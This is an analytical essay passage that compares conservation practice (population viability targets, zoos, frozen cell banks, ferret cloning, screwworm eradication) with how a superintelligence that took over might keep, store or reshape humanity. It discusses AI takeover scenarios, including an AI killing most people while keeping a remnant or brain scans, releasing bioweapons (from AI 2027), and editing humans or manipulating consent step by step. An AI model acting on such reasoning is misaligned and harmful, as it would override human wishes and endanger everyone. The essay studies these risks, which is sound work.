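Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argued for doubling both numbers in the 50/500 rule. They concluded that an effective population size of 50 is too small to prevent inbreeding from harming wild populations over five generations, and that 500 is too small to preserve the ability to evolve indefinitely. Franklin and two colleagues defended the original rule. The reply, *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*, claims to refute their defense and also calls for doubling the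 Red List's corresponding population thresholds.

Biologists also disagree about how many individuals a population needs to survive. Traill, Brook and colleagues (2009), in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, reviewed several decades of estimates and concluded that populations generally need thousands of individuals, not hundreds. Curtis Flather and colleagues replied in 2011 that no single number suits every species, because estimates differ enormously even between populations of the same species. Bradshaw (2014), in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few*, says that anyone aiming for fewer than thousands is "managing for extinction", whether they mean to or not. But if managers accept a high universal target, they may give up on a small population they could have rescued.

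The dispute hardly matters for humanity. Wild populations often have about ten animals for every one counted in the effective population size. At that ratio, and with eight billion people alive, the targets are as follows.

| Target | People needed | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size of 50 | 500 | 1 in 16 million |
| Effective size of 500 | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Effective size of 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
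| A thousand times the last | 10 million | 1 in 800 |

An AI that kept 10,000 people would let 99.9999 per cent of humanity die. Even if it kept a thousand times the strictest genetic target, as in the last row, nearly 99.9 per cent would die.

A small group of survivors could carry nearly all of humanity's genetic variation. By the usual measure, a random sample of *N* people carries, on average, 1 − 1/(2*N*) of the variation in the population it came from. Fifty people would carry 99 per cent and 10,000 would carry 99.995 per cent, although many rare variants would disappear.

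After the catastrophe, the Red List would at first classify humanity as critically endangered, because its criteria include a steep fall in numbers over the past three generations. If the 10,000 survivors then held steady for three generations, or roughly 80 years, the assessment would no longer count that fall. A stable population qualifies as vulnerable on numbers alone only if it has fewer than 1,000 mature members.

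### Humanity as a conservationist might value it

An AI that valued humanity as conservationists value a species could therefore satisfy premises 2, 3 and 4 and achieve its aim even if almost everyone died. It would fail premise 5, because people want themselves and those they love to go on living. A scope-insensitive AI could keep only a remnant because it didn't care about numbers, while a conservationist AI could do so because a remnant was enough to meet its population target. The death estimates in Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes are consistent with such outcomes, since he expects far more deaths than his chance of extinction alone would account for.

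Conservationists don't usually cull a species they want to save down to its minimum viable population. A manager with 50,000 rhinoceroses would not shoot 40,000 of them just because 10,000 are enough for the species to survive. But the manager might let a developer have the land that the other 40,000 live on, if the developer offered enough for it. An AI that needs the space for its industry is closer to this second situation.

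Humans look more like the barred owl in this comparison than the spotted owl people tend to imagine, because they are numerous, have spread far beyond their original range and have driven many other species towards extinction. An AI that cared impartially about species would have a conservationist's reasons to reduce human numbers, but would not exempt people as conservationists usually do.

Paul Christiano's argument avoids much of this problem because he defines kindness by what weak beings that already exist want, not as conservation. A kind AI would not kill eight billion people who wanted to live and keep 10,000, and it would see no value in the stored cells. It also wouldn't need to value the species to preserve it. If people want children and grandchildren, helping them get what they want will keep humanity going as a side effect.

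But conservation is then weaker evidence for his view. Under the owl plan, people go to great trouble to save a species while ignoring what some 450,000 individual birds would want. Better evidence for Christiano would be what people do for animals that aren't rare, such as rescuing injured pigeons or passing laws against cruelty. Wallach and colleagues have roughly his kind of concern, but they are arguing against standard practice in their field.

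## Zoos, frozen zoos and seed banks

Some species survive only in human care, though Holmes Rolston denied that a zoo can preserve a species. *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) counted 52 animal and 43 plant species known to have existed only in human care at some time since 1950. By 2022, 12 of these 95 species were living in the wild again, 11 had died out, and 72 still existed only in zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens and seed banks.

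Species end up surviving only in human care for different reasons. Conservationists took two species of lizard from Christmas Island into captivity in 2009, three years before the last sighting in the wild. The Socorro dove survives by luck, because a bird breeder in California acquired 17 from their Pacific island in 1925, decades before the wild population collapsed. Some southern African cycads disappeared from the wild because collectors dug them up to sell, and the only ones left are now in collections.

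### Breeding animals in captivity

Of all the ex situ methods, a zoo keeps the most of a species, since its animals still eat, mate and raise young. Breeding programmes usually rely on a *studbook*, a record of each animal's parents. A coordinator uses it to recommend which animals should mate, and which should move to another zoo to do so, in order to avoid inbreeding. This makes a small population go further. Captive populations of threatened species average about four animals for every one counted in the effective size, fewer than is usual in the wild. To reach Franklin's effective size of 500, zoos therefore need

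500 / 0.26 ≈ 1,900

animals. Four-fifths of the extinct-in-the-wild animals whose numbers Smith and colleagues could find fall short of that, and half have fewer than 500 individuals. Many also started badly. Geneticists recommend founding a captive population with at least 30 to 50 animals, but eight of the 13 species with good records began with fewer than 30.

Zoos don't always follow the coordinator's advice either. In a set of mostly North American programmes, they made 57 per cent of the recommended transfers, and only 20 per cent of the recommended pairs bred. The Socorro dove has now spent about 37 generations in captivity. If its effective size had been 50 throughout, it would have kept

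0.99³⁷ ≈ 69 per cent

of the genetic variation it started with.

Animals also adapt to captivity. Those that tolerate cages and keepers tend to have more offspring, so their descendants may do better in a zoo and worse in the wild. The risk is greater in large, genetically varied populations, which are otherwise the safest.

Some of what a species loses in captivity is not genetic. The Hawaiian crow vanished from the wild in 2002. Ann Tanimoto and colleagues compared old recordings of wild crows with those of captive ones and found that the captive birds no longer gave the calls that wild pairs had used to claim territory. Between 2016 and 2019, biologists released 30 captive-bred crows on the island of Hawaii after training them to fear hawks. Most died, many of them killed by hawks, and in 2020 the biologists returned the last five to captivity.

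Père David's deer did far better. Around 1900, as the last ones in China were dying, the Duke of Bedford gathered 18 from European zoos on his estate in England. After more than 35 years of releases, over 9,000 live across their old range in China, though Red List assessors still class the species as extinct in the wild because they don't yet consider any herd fully wild. Eighteen is well below the recommended number of founders, so a species that misses the target can still recover.

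Captive breeding can be far cheaper than restoring habitat, as it was in Ward and colleagues' plan for Australia, but keepers have to feed the animals every day for as long as the habitat is missing.

### Plants in gardens and seeds in vaults

Botanic gardens grow roughly 30 per cent of the world's known plant species, often with only one or a few plants of each. Of the 39 plant species that are extinct in the wild, six grow at a single institution, and at least seven populations descend from a single individual. Conservationists have tried to return only nine of the 39 to the wild, compared with 22 of the 33 animal species that are extinct in the wild. Nobody knows where seven South American species of angel's trumpet grew in the wild.

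A seed bank can preserve far more of a plant species' genetic variety than a collection of growing plants can, since thousands of seeds from different parents fit in one jar. At the Millennium Seed Bank in southern England, staff from the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, dry the seeds, seal them and freeze them at −20 °C. From time to time they germinate a few to check that the rest are still alive. The bank holds about 2.5 billion seeds from some 40,000 wild species. Frozen seeds may stay alive for hundreds of years, and in 2005 researchers in Israel grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old that had lain in dry ground.

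The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, stores spare copies of more than 1.3 million samples from other seed banks, nearly all of them crops. Norway built it for about $9 million, or $7 for each sample it now holds, and later spent more than twice the construction cost on improvements after water got into the entrance tunnel. In 2015, after war had cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, they withdrew their spare samples, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seeds back to Svalbard. The vault worked as intended, but it is poor evidence that people look after species they have no use for, because they had an obvious reason to protect wheat and barley.

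Wild plants that people don't eat get less attention than food crops. Of the 39 plants that are extinct in the wild, Smith and colleagues could assess 35, and they predict that 31 of those have seeds that would survive drying. Yet dedicated seed banks report holding only 11 of the 39. Even well-stored seeds don't adapt as the climate and local pests change, and the insects that pollinated their ancestors may be gone by the time someone plants them.

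### Frozen cells

Zoo animals produce nothing as easy to store as a seed, but biologists can freeze their sperm, eggs and embryos. They can also grow cells from a scrap of skin and store them in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. About 50 years ago in San Diego, Kurt Benirschke started a collection of this kind that became known as the Frozen Zoo. According to the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, it has living cells from over 11,500 individuals of 1,337 species, almost twice as many individuals as live in the city's zoo and safari park together. Species360, which runs a database of zoo animals, describes it as the largest such collection in the world. A newer European bank has stored samples from 428 species since 2020, according to *Species Preserved* by Nature's SAFE.

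To clone an animal from a skin cell, a laboratory puts the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, then places the resulting embryo in a female who can carry it. If the species has too few females to spare, the egg and the surrogate mother have to come from a closely related species.

The black-footed ferret is the most advanced case. People thought the species was extinct until a small population turned up in Wyoming in 1981, and every ferret in the later breeding programme descended from just seven animals. A female named Willa died in 1988 without leaving descendants in that population, but the Frozen Zoo had her cells. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) quotes the US Fish and Wildlife Service as saying her genes contained three times the diversity of the living population.

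A clone of Willa called Elizabeth Ann was born in December 2020, and two more, Antonia and Noreen, followed in 2023. Antonia had two surviving kits in 2024. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* (2025) reports four more litters, totalling 12 kits, in summer 2025. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have died. *Five Years Later*, from Revive & Restore, which helped produce the clones, counts 15 ferrets with Willa's genes in the breeding programme, making Willa its eighth founder. Ordinary breeding could not have recovered those genes. But Antonia is a different ferret from Willa. She was raised in captivity and has none of what Willa learned on the prairie.

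The clones have not yet helped ferrets in the wild, which number a little over 300. After the 2024 births, WyoFile's *Cloning of endangered ferrets moving fast making history* reported that the government had no plans to release any clones. Releases of ferrets that aren't clones have gone badly even around Meeteetse, the Wyoming town where the species turned up in 1981. Koshmrl (2026), in *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*, reports that wildlife managers began returning ferrets there in 2016. Plague broke out in 2018 and 2019, and by 2020 they could confirm only one ferret. They released more, including 18 in 2022, but plague returned the next year. In 2025 they again found one ferret, and in August 2026, after a couple of hundred hours of searching, they found none. They suspect plague and drought. Koshmrl (2026), in *Black-footed ferrets aren’t thriving anywhere*, reports that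 the ferrets have done better in Shirley Basin, also in Wyoming, but aren't flourishing anywhere.

Frozen material is almost all that remains of the northern white rhinoceros. The last two, Najin and her daughter Fatu, live under guard in Kenya, and neither can carry a calf. The BioRescue consortium collects eggs, fertilises them with stored sperm, and transfers the embryos to southern white rhinos, a related subspecies. It practised first with southern white embryos. The Max Delbrück Center's *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo* reports that in September 2023 one of these produced the first rhino pregnancy from an embryo transfer. According to BioRescue, it took 13 transfers to achieve the pregnancy. The surrogate mother died of an infection, and the team found a healthy male fetus, 70 days old and 6.4 centimetres long.

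The northern white embryos have not done as well. BioRescue's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) counts 39 embryos so far and six transfers by April 2026, without one lasting pregnancy. Six failures don't prove much. If each transfer had a one-in-ten chance of producing a calf, six in a row would fail more than half the time, since

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

and the 33 remaining embryos would yield about three calves on average. But a few calves would make a very narrow start. Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left* (2026) notes that all the recent eggs have come from Fatu, who is 26. The consortium also has living cells from 12 northern white rhinos, and it hopes that stem-cell methods will eventually turn such cells into eggs and sperm. A calf born next year could learn from Najin and Fatu how northern white rhinos behave. One born after their deaths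 could learn only from the southern subspecies.

### Genomes and the last smallpox

A genome sequence, the letters of an organism's DNA stored in a computer file, keeps the least of a species and is the easiest to copy. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reports a plan to sequence the more than 2,300 species protected by the US Endangered Species Act and to freeze their tissue and reproductive cells. The partners are the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the charitable arm of Colossal Biosciences, a company that wants to bring back the woolly mammoth. The charity has raised $100 million for all its work. If it spent everything on this plan, it could make a single payment of about $43,000 per species, which is about a twentieth of the yearly cost of conserving a typical threatened bird in McCarthy's model.

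Nobody can yet turn a genome stored as a computer file into an animal. Someone would have to write the sequence into the cell of a living relative, and so far laboratories can write only small parts of a sequence. The "dire wolves" that Colossal announced in 2025 were grey wolves with 20 edits to their DNA.

Viruses are much simpler. In 2016 a team at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a virus that had apparently died out, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work cost about $100,000. The same methods could probably rebuild its relative smallpox, which people deliberately wiped out. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over until only two official collections remained, in Atlanta and Siberia. In 1996 the members of the World Health Organization agreed to destroy those by 1999, but they have postponed it ever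 since, mainly so that scientists can test vaccines and drugs against the live virus. In 2014 staff clearing out a cold room in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still held live virus.

People keep smallpox samples for research, not because they value the virus. An AI that saw humans as a danger, as Nate Soares expects, could kill everyone and still keep some human cells or brain scans under guard in case it needed to study them. It could do this without caring about humans even slightly, so the samples would not be evidence that it was kind.

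### Human counterparts

People who write about AI takeover have imagined most of these methods applied to humans. A population confined to a reserve or a sealed shelter would be most like a zoo. It would preserve human bodies, families and languages, and people might lose less of their culture than the crows did because they can learn from books as well as from their elders. A few thousand people could choose their own partners, but with only 50 founders the AI would have to decide who had children with whom, as a studbook coordinator does, to preserve as much genetic variety as possible.

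Uploads have no real counterpart in conservation. The Frozen Zoo stores an animal's genes but not its mind, whereas an upload would keep a person's mind and discard the body, including its genes. An uploaded person could still talk, work and make friends for as long as the AI ran the program.

A superintelligence could also store records of humans without keeping humanity alive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has an ending in which companies and governments race ahead with AI they can't control. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill nearly everybody, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". Within a few years, a memory bank holds these scans and the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans. The AI also breeds human-like creatures that approve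 of everything it does, but it never revives anyone. *AI 2027* calls the stored records "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era", so it evidently doesn't count them as humanity's survival.

One contributor to the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that a very stingy superintelligence could do without the scans by letting everyone die and restarting humanity later from genetic data. AIs pretending to be human would raise the first children, and internet archives would supply the culture. The contributor acknowledges that this kills everybody now living, but counts it as preserving the future of humanity. This repeats the rhinoceros thought experiment, except that the replacements arrive after a long gap and are raised by strangers.

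### Whether a stored person has survived

In his exchange with Paul Christiano, Soares said that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. If industry destroyed their bodies and an AI later ran a stored copy of their brains, they would call that death, even if the copy had a lovely future. He had therefore seen no need to qualify his prediction that everyone would die. Christiano's objections partly persuaded him that omitting this possibility could mislead people, and he considered mentioning it in footnotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

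Christiano agreed that the distinction matters if an AI will give up only a trillionth of its resources for people. He doesn't think anyone has to die if it will give up a billionth, which fits Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for uploads and a habitable Earth. If an AI will give up a share between those two, humanity's survival could depend on whether storage counts as survival.

Some people think a person survives only if the same living brain carries on. Another contributor to the same discussion took a similar view of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them. This contributor compared a copy with similar memories to a twin who had split off unusually late, and didn't care about having one. They also doubted that a frozen brain could ever restart, because nobody can revive a frozen mouse, and worried about who would maintain the freezers during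 a crisis.

Their opponent replied that a superintelligence could work out the person's mind from the positions of the molecules in the frozen brain, without restarting it, because the connections between brain cells are large compared with molecules and damage would leave traces. A storage vessel loses about 1 per cent of its liquid nitrogen a day, so a full one would be dry in about 100 days if nobody topped it up. Topping it up needs no electricity on site. The cells of the northern white rhinos are stored the same way.

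This reply assumes that the pattern of a mind is what matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that what matters in survival is that someone carries on your memories, intentions and character, and that this could be about as good as ordinary survival even if that person was not strictly you.

Suppose an AI scans a woman's brain, leaves her unharmed, and comes back an hour later to kill her. On Parfit's view she loses little more than that hour, since a copy with the rest of her memories can go on living. She would probably still run, and her fear counts in favour of the view that the brain matters, though it might only be an instinct that evolved before anyone could make copies.

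Some heart operations make the other side's view harder to dismiss. Surgeons cool the patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, then warm them up again. Nearly everyone agrees that a patient who wakes up has survived, so a mind can stop completely and resume. The two sides disagree about whether it has to resume in the same brain.

The answers differ again if the test is whether *Homo sapiens* continues as a living, breeding species.

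| What the AI keeps | Same brain carries on | Memories and character carry on | The species carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confined population | Yes, for those kept | Yes, for those kept | Yes |
| Running uploads | No | Yes | No |
| Stored brain scans | No | Only if the AI runs them | No |
| Stored genomes or cells | No | No | Only if the AI grows people from them |

Only the confined population passes all three tests, and it passes the first two only for the people inside. The tests don't cover premise 5, which requires human life in a form that humans want. Greenblatt's rule that uploading is death for anyone who would object to it after thinking it over comes closest to testing that. Under this rule, the same scan could save one person and kill another, and an AI that was kind in Christiano's sense would have to ask each person first.

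Stored scans and genomes pass no test of preservation unless the AI later decides to use them, and it might never do so. Seventy-two species survive only in human care, and conservationists have never tried to return 41 of them to the wild. Sometimes they have nowhere to put a species. Guam is still unsafe for the Guam kingfisher because the snakes that wiped it out there remain. In 2024 conservationists released nine of the birds on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres away, where the species had never lived. An AI that had covered the Earth with factories would likewise have to build somewhere for revived humans to live, which would take far more of its resources than keeping the scans and genomes in storage.

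## Whether a preserved humanity would be left unaltered

An AI could keep eight billion people alive on a habitable Earth and still change what they were like. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would want to preserve humanity at all, but they expect that if it did, it would also change it. Their argument, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with what people would do to nature if they had no technological limits.

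### Parasites with an anaesthetic

Jewel wasps, botflies and screwworm flies raise their young on living animals, and the larvae eat the host from inside. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most people would keep these insects unchanged if given the choice. A genetic engineer might make the larvae release an anaesthetic as they fed, or make the adults lay their eggs in plants. The engineer could truthfully say that the screwworm had survived, but it would have been altered to make it more acceptable to people.

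An AI's wish to preserve humans would likewise be one preference among many. It might find some human state of mind as repellent as people find the screwworm's way of feeding, and breed humans who never felt lonely, or humans without music. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real changes to be harder to predict. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they add that the AI's other preferences would distort a small wish for people to get what they want.

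This is awkward for Paul Christiano, who argued that an AI with a large jumble of preferences would probably have a kind one among them. If it has ten thousand preferences, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, it will have about ten kind ones. But suppose each also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an objection to some feature of human life. The chance that the AI has no such objection is

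0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent,

and on average it has ten. Altering people would take few resources, so even a faint objection could decide the matter if nothing opposed it. On Christiano's definition, though, the kind preferences would oppose it, because they are wishes for people to get what they want, and few people want an AI to redesign them. The jumble alone doesn't settle which side would win.

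One contributor to a LessWrong discussion of the dispute made a similar point about dogs, which people like but would also like to be prettier, more obedient and less messy. The contributor thought that people who loved their country's culture, if they could rewrite any detail of it, would change it so much that some of their compatriots would find the result abhorrent. The contributor conceded that hardly anyone would take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their own preferences, but expected an AI to care about people the way people care about animals or cultures.

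Dogs are better evidence than parasites, because people altered dogs out of affection as well as for their usefulness. Breeders gave pugs faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. But wolves still exist, and conservationists try to keep dog genes out of them. Zoo geneticists also regard adaptation to captivity as a danger to a species. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires people to want to alter the same animals they want to preserve, but the people who most want to preserve a wild species often work hard to avoid changing it.

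### The campaign against the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a test of what people do when they can change nature. The female fly lays her eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Hundreds of larvae burrow through the flesh and eventually kill an untreated host. In 1957 the US Department of Agriculture began fighting the fly with the *sterile insect technique*. Workers rear huge numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them, usually from planes. A wild female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring.

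Suppose that a wild population would grow fivefold in each generation if every mating were fertile, and that a million wild males face nine million sterile ones that are just as attractive. One mating in ten is then fertile, and the next generation is

5 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 500,000

males. If workers release nine million more, the sterile males now outnumber the wild ones by 18 to 1. The wild population falls to about 132,000 males, then 9,500, then 50, and then none. With only three million sterile males, a quarter of the matings would be fertile and the wild population would grow. The technique can therefore finish off a population completely, but only if there are enough sterile flies at the start.

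The United States was free of screwworm by 1966, and it worked with its neighbours to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America. Sterile flies from a plant in Panama then kept it from spreading back north past the Darién Gap, the stretch of rainforest on the Colombian border, until 2023. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reports more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases in Central America and Mexico by October 2026. The first US case of the outbreak, confirmed on 3 June, was a three-week-old calf in Texas. The US had only 48 cases by the end of August, but Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, gives a total of 128 by 12 November, across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

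The screwworm was still spreading at the end of November, and *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) describes a shortage of sterile flies. The Panama plant makes about 100 million a week, but experts think it would take 500 million to drive the screwworm back to the Darién Gap. The United States released that many in the 1960s and 1970s, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, but the plants that produced them closed long ago. A delay could do serious damage, because American cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 the next year.

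Genetic engineering may help. About half the flies from the Panama plant are females, which are useless for the purpose. *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest* (Polansek and Schlitz, 2026) describes a modified strain, NovoFly, that produces only males. In July researchers were preparing to test it outdoors in mesh cages in Panama, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed approving it. Nobody yet knows whether the modified males can fly far enough to find wild mates.

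Most of this effort is meant to protect cattle. A widespread infestation could cost the Texas livestock industry more than $1 billion, and the Department of Agriculture has announced about $105 million for projects to improve detection, control and eradication. The $105 million is roughly the low estimate, from McCarthy's 2012 data, of what the world was spending each year on all threatened birds. None of the work is meant to alter the larvae so that they numb their hosts or feed on plants instead. People have the power to do something about the screwworm and have chosen to get rid of it, so it is better evidence that humans eliminate species they dislike than that they preserve them in an improved form.

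### Whether to finish the job

Screwworms still live across most of South America, so the species is not close to extinction. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* whether people should ever deliberately wipe out a species everywhere. The 19 authors include ethicists, ecologists and social scientists who took part in a workshop in May 2024. One of them, the entomologist Maxwell Scott, helped develop NovoFly.

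Three genetic methods could make complete eradication affordable. The first uses a modified strain whose female larvae die unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders can keep a colony going with the drug and withhold it from the flies they mean to release, so that only males survive. The second releases fertile males carrying the modification, without using radiation. They mate in the wild, their daughters die, and their sons pass the trait on for a few generations. The third is a *gene drive*, which nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, and which can keep spreading for many generations.

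The case for extinction rests on the pain the larvae cause, the threat to food supplies, and people's extra responsibility for animals in their care. The fly's return to Central America also suggests that only complete eradication would be permanent. The case against it is that the screwworm may limit deer numbers and feed some predators, and may have value simply as a species. But Kaebnick and colleagues know of no substantial environmental harm where the fly has already been eliminated, and point out that philosophers dispute whether a species has value in itself. Most of the group found the case for extinction compelling. In The Hastings Center's later article *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, a member of the project stresses that economic interest alone would not have been enough.

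Kaebnick and colleagues see no need to exterminate the *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes that carry malaria, even though the disease kills more than half a million people a year. Malaria would end if its parasite, *Plasmodium*, died out, and people could eliminate the parasite with bed nets, treatment, a vaccine and perhaps a gene drive that makes mosquitoes unable to carry it. That gene drive is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, since the mosquito would survive in a form that no longer hurt anyone.

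Kaebnick's group was most cautious about house mice and two species of rat, which eat endangered birds on islands. A gene drive that produced offspring of mostly one sex would be kinder than poison, but a modified animal might escape to the mainland. The group would not accept more than a negligible risk of losing any of these species worldwide, and knows of no one who would, even though all three are widely regarded as pests. They conclude that deliberate extinction is acceptable only in extremely rare cases.

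They also describe a double standard among conservation biologists, who often say that all species have equal intrinsic value but remove parasites from endangered animals even when the parasite can live on no other host, as with the California condor louse. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the human wish to preserve nature is mixed with other feelings, including a dislike of parasites.

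### Suffering in the wild

Parasites are easy to dislike because they hurt other animals, but some people would change nature more broadly for the sake of the animals in it. They argue that pain is as bad for a deer as for a dog, and that many wild animals suffer it in very short lives. A female screwworm may lay up to 3,000 eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring live to breed. Screwworm flies may feel nothing, but many fish and frogs also produce thousands of young that die early. In a 2010 essay, the philosopher Jeff McMahan concluded that people have reason to want carnivorous species to die out, if their extinction would not cause more harm than it prevented.

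One objection to removing predators is that deer may then multiply until they starve, so a well-meant change could increase suffering. Another concerns who has the right to decide. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare communities of wild animals to sovereign nations, which outsiders may sometimes help but should not run. Other people value wildness itself, as John Muir did when he defended rattlesnakes.

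Yudkowsky and Soares discuss people with unlimited technology, who could answer the practical objection by using contraceptives to keep deer numbers steady. Technology wouldn't answer the objections of Donaldson and Kymlicka or of Muir, so how much of nature these people would alter depends on how many of them shared those objections. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows how the human wish to preserve nature would develop.

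Support for intervening today is broadest where people benefit. Kaebnick and colleagues report that releases of sterile flies have met little or no public resistance. Conservationists disagree about genetic engineering even when it is meant to help a species survive, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Is Synthetic Biology Worth the Risk?* (2026). Support for sparing wild animals pain for its own sake comes mainly from some philosophers and advocacy groups, and it hardly influences policy. The US National Park Service, for example, has let elk starve. European governments have scattered baits that vaccinate foxes against rabies, but chiefly to protect people and domestic animals.

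The claim about people is right for a few parasites and disease carriers, and unproven for most of nature. That may be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because an AI would have to dislike only one thing about humans to start editing them. If it disliked the same things we do, it might begin with our appetite for meat. People kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, and an AI that pitied them would have the same reason to alter us as we have to alter the screwworm. Removing loneliness or music would be different, because neither hurts another species. The closest human parallel would be redesigning gazelles because we disapproved of their fear.

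### Ways to satisfy a preference

An AI that was kind in Christiano's sense would not edit people against their will. In their 2023 exchange, Soares granted that an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to this kindness, which he calls pseudokindness, might well give existing humans an enjoyable future if it satisfied their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubts that it would. On their book's website, he and Yudkowsky list ways an AI could try to give "free people getting what they want" a small share of the universe and ruin them.

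| What the AI does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Grants every wish, with no safeguards | Humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it |
| Separates people and grants each of them limited wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or their lives |
| Satisfies every apparent desire in a small habitable world | People get cruelty and revenge as well as love |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s forever | People grow wiser but cannot change the rules |
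| Counts nearly all living things as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |

They call these examples rather than predictions. In the exchange itself, Soares asked what such an AI would do with a baby. The baby presumably has no wish to grow up, so an AI that followed the baby's present wishes might keep it a baby. A better helper would ask what the baby would want if it knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky calls its *extrapolated volition*. But there are many ways to work that out, and people's behaviour, considered opinions and passing urges all suggest different answers. Soares finds it fairly believable that many minds would care slightly about satisfying weaker beings' preferences in some sense. He is much more sceptical that they would care about those beings' extrapolated preferences.

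Soares also doubts that humans would pass the test. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano said that people would drop a form of help that the creatures hated. Soares replied that he was more worried about help that the creatures accepted one step at a time.

In one hypothetical case, a woman asks an AI to cure her loneliness. Once cured, she no longer misses her friends, so she agrees to move somewhere quieter. With nobody to talk to, she lets the AI simplify her mind to save resources. She consents to every change, but would have refused the first if she had known where it would lead. Asking her each time doesn't protect her, because every answer after the first comes from someone the AI has already altered.

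Christiano answered with a story in which humans are the powerful species. Weaker creatures, who can speak clearly and whose wishes are about as consistent as ours, are waiting for us to arrive. One hopes that humans might leave them in peace with a trillionth of the universe, since humans gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a little. Another insists that humans will have such strong opinions about alien society that human help will be as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second creature is wrong about us, and that most people would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. He argues that respecting someone's wishes usually involves respecting their independence, and that a helper can do that without a complete theory of what they would want after endless reflection.

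Soares still thought that people might harm such creatures by granting their requests, because it is easy to give someone power before they have the wisdom to use it. He said that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and that some would commit themselves to one permanently if they could.

The two men were partly defending different claims. Christiano wanted to show that a slightly kind AI would not do something to people that they considered as bad as death, and asking people what they want is a good way to avoid that. Another participant similarly argued that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep human preference that almost any attempt to read our wishes should detect it. Soares was asking whether people would get a future they would have chosen, which is closer to premise 5. By the end he had come somewhat closer to expecting a misaligned AI to warp people instead of killing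 them. He added that it might also wreck civilisation by confining it and then giving people power they weren't ready for.

### Leaving people alone

A commenter on the exchange asked why a helper who feared doing harm couldn't do nothing. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, proposed doing nothing as the starting point. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed computation, a program that receives nothing from outside, and let it run indefinitely on a fixed share of computing power. For people with bodies, the equivalent would be an Earth that the AI fenced off and otherwise ignored.

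Nesov thinks that a helper who thinks in terms of preferences will tend to meddle, because there is always some unsatisfied wish. Non-interference avoids this, and an AI could practise it without knowing what anyone wanted. It is also simple, and Soares had found it more plausible that an AI might share a simple human trait than a complicated one. Humans occasionally practise non-interference. India, for example, forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have shot arrows at visitors.

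However, isolation would not make people safe. As Nesov observed, humanity is now in danger from AI that people are building without any outside involvement. Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes an AI that digitises everyone and leaves them alone in a simulated world, where the first people to master the system become dictators until the stars die out. Strict non-interference would also mean letting a human famine run its course, as the Park Service does when elk starve.

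The AI would also have its own reasons to interfere. People left completely alone could build a rival superintelligence, so the AI would probably watch them and stop certain kinds of research. Nesov's proposal therefore needs a rule about which outside influences are acceptable. He points to work on *boundaries*, which is about what kinds of contact a person or society can have with its surroundings without being corrupted. Such a rule might allow a ban on building superintelligence, but it would forbid the AI from slowly steering people's tastes. The AI would follow the rule only if it cared about the difference, and Soares would ask why training should make it care.

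### Being able to say no

The biggest difference between humans and endangered animals is that humans can say what they want. A rhinoceros can't tell its keepers whether it would rather face the risks of living in the wild. Kaebnick and colleagues want local people, especially Indigenous peoples, to have a large say in decisions about releasing modified organisms, and they think people far away may also have a stake in a species' extinction. They would consult only humans, because a fly can't state a preference. If people harm animals mainly by misunderstanding them, the record of conservation makes a kind AI look more dangerous than it would be, since people could correct its mistakes.

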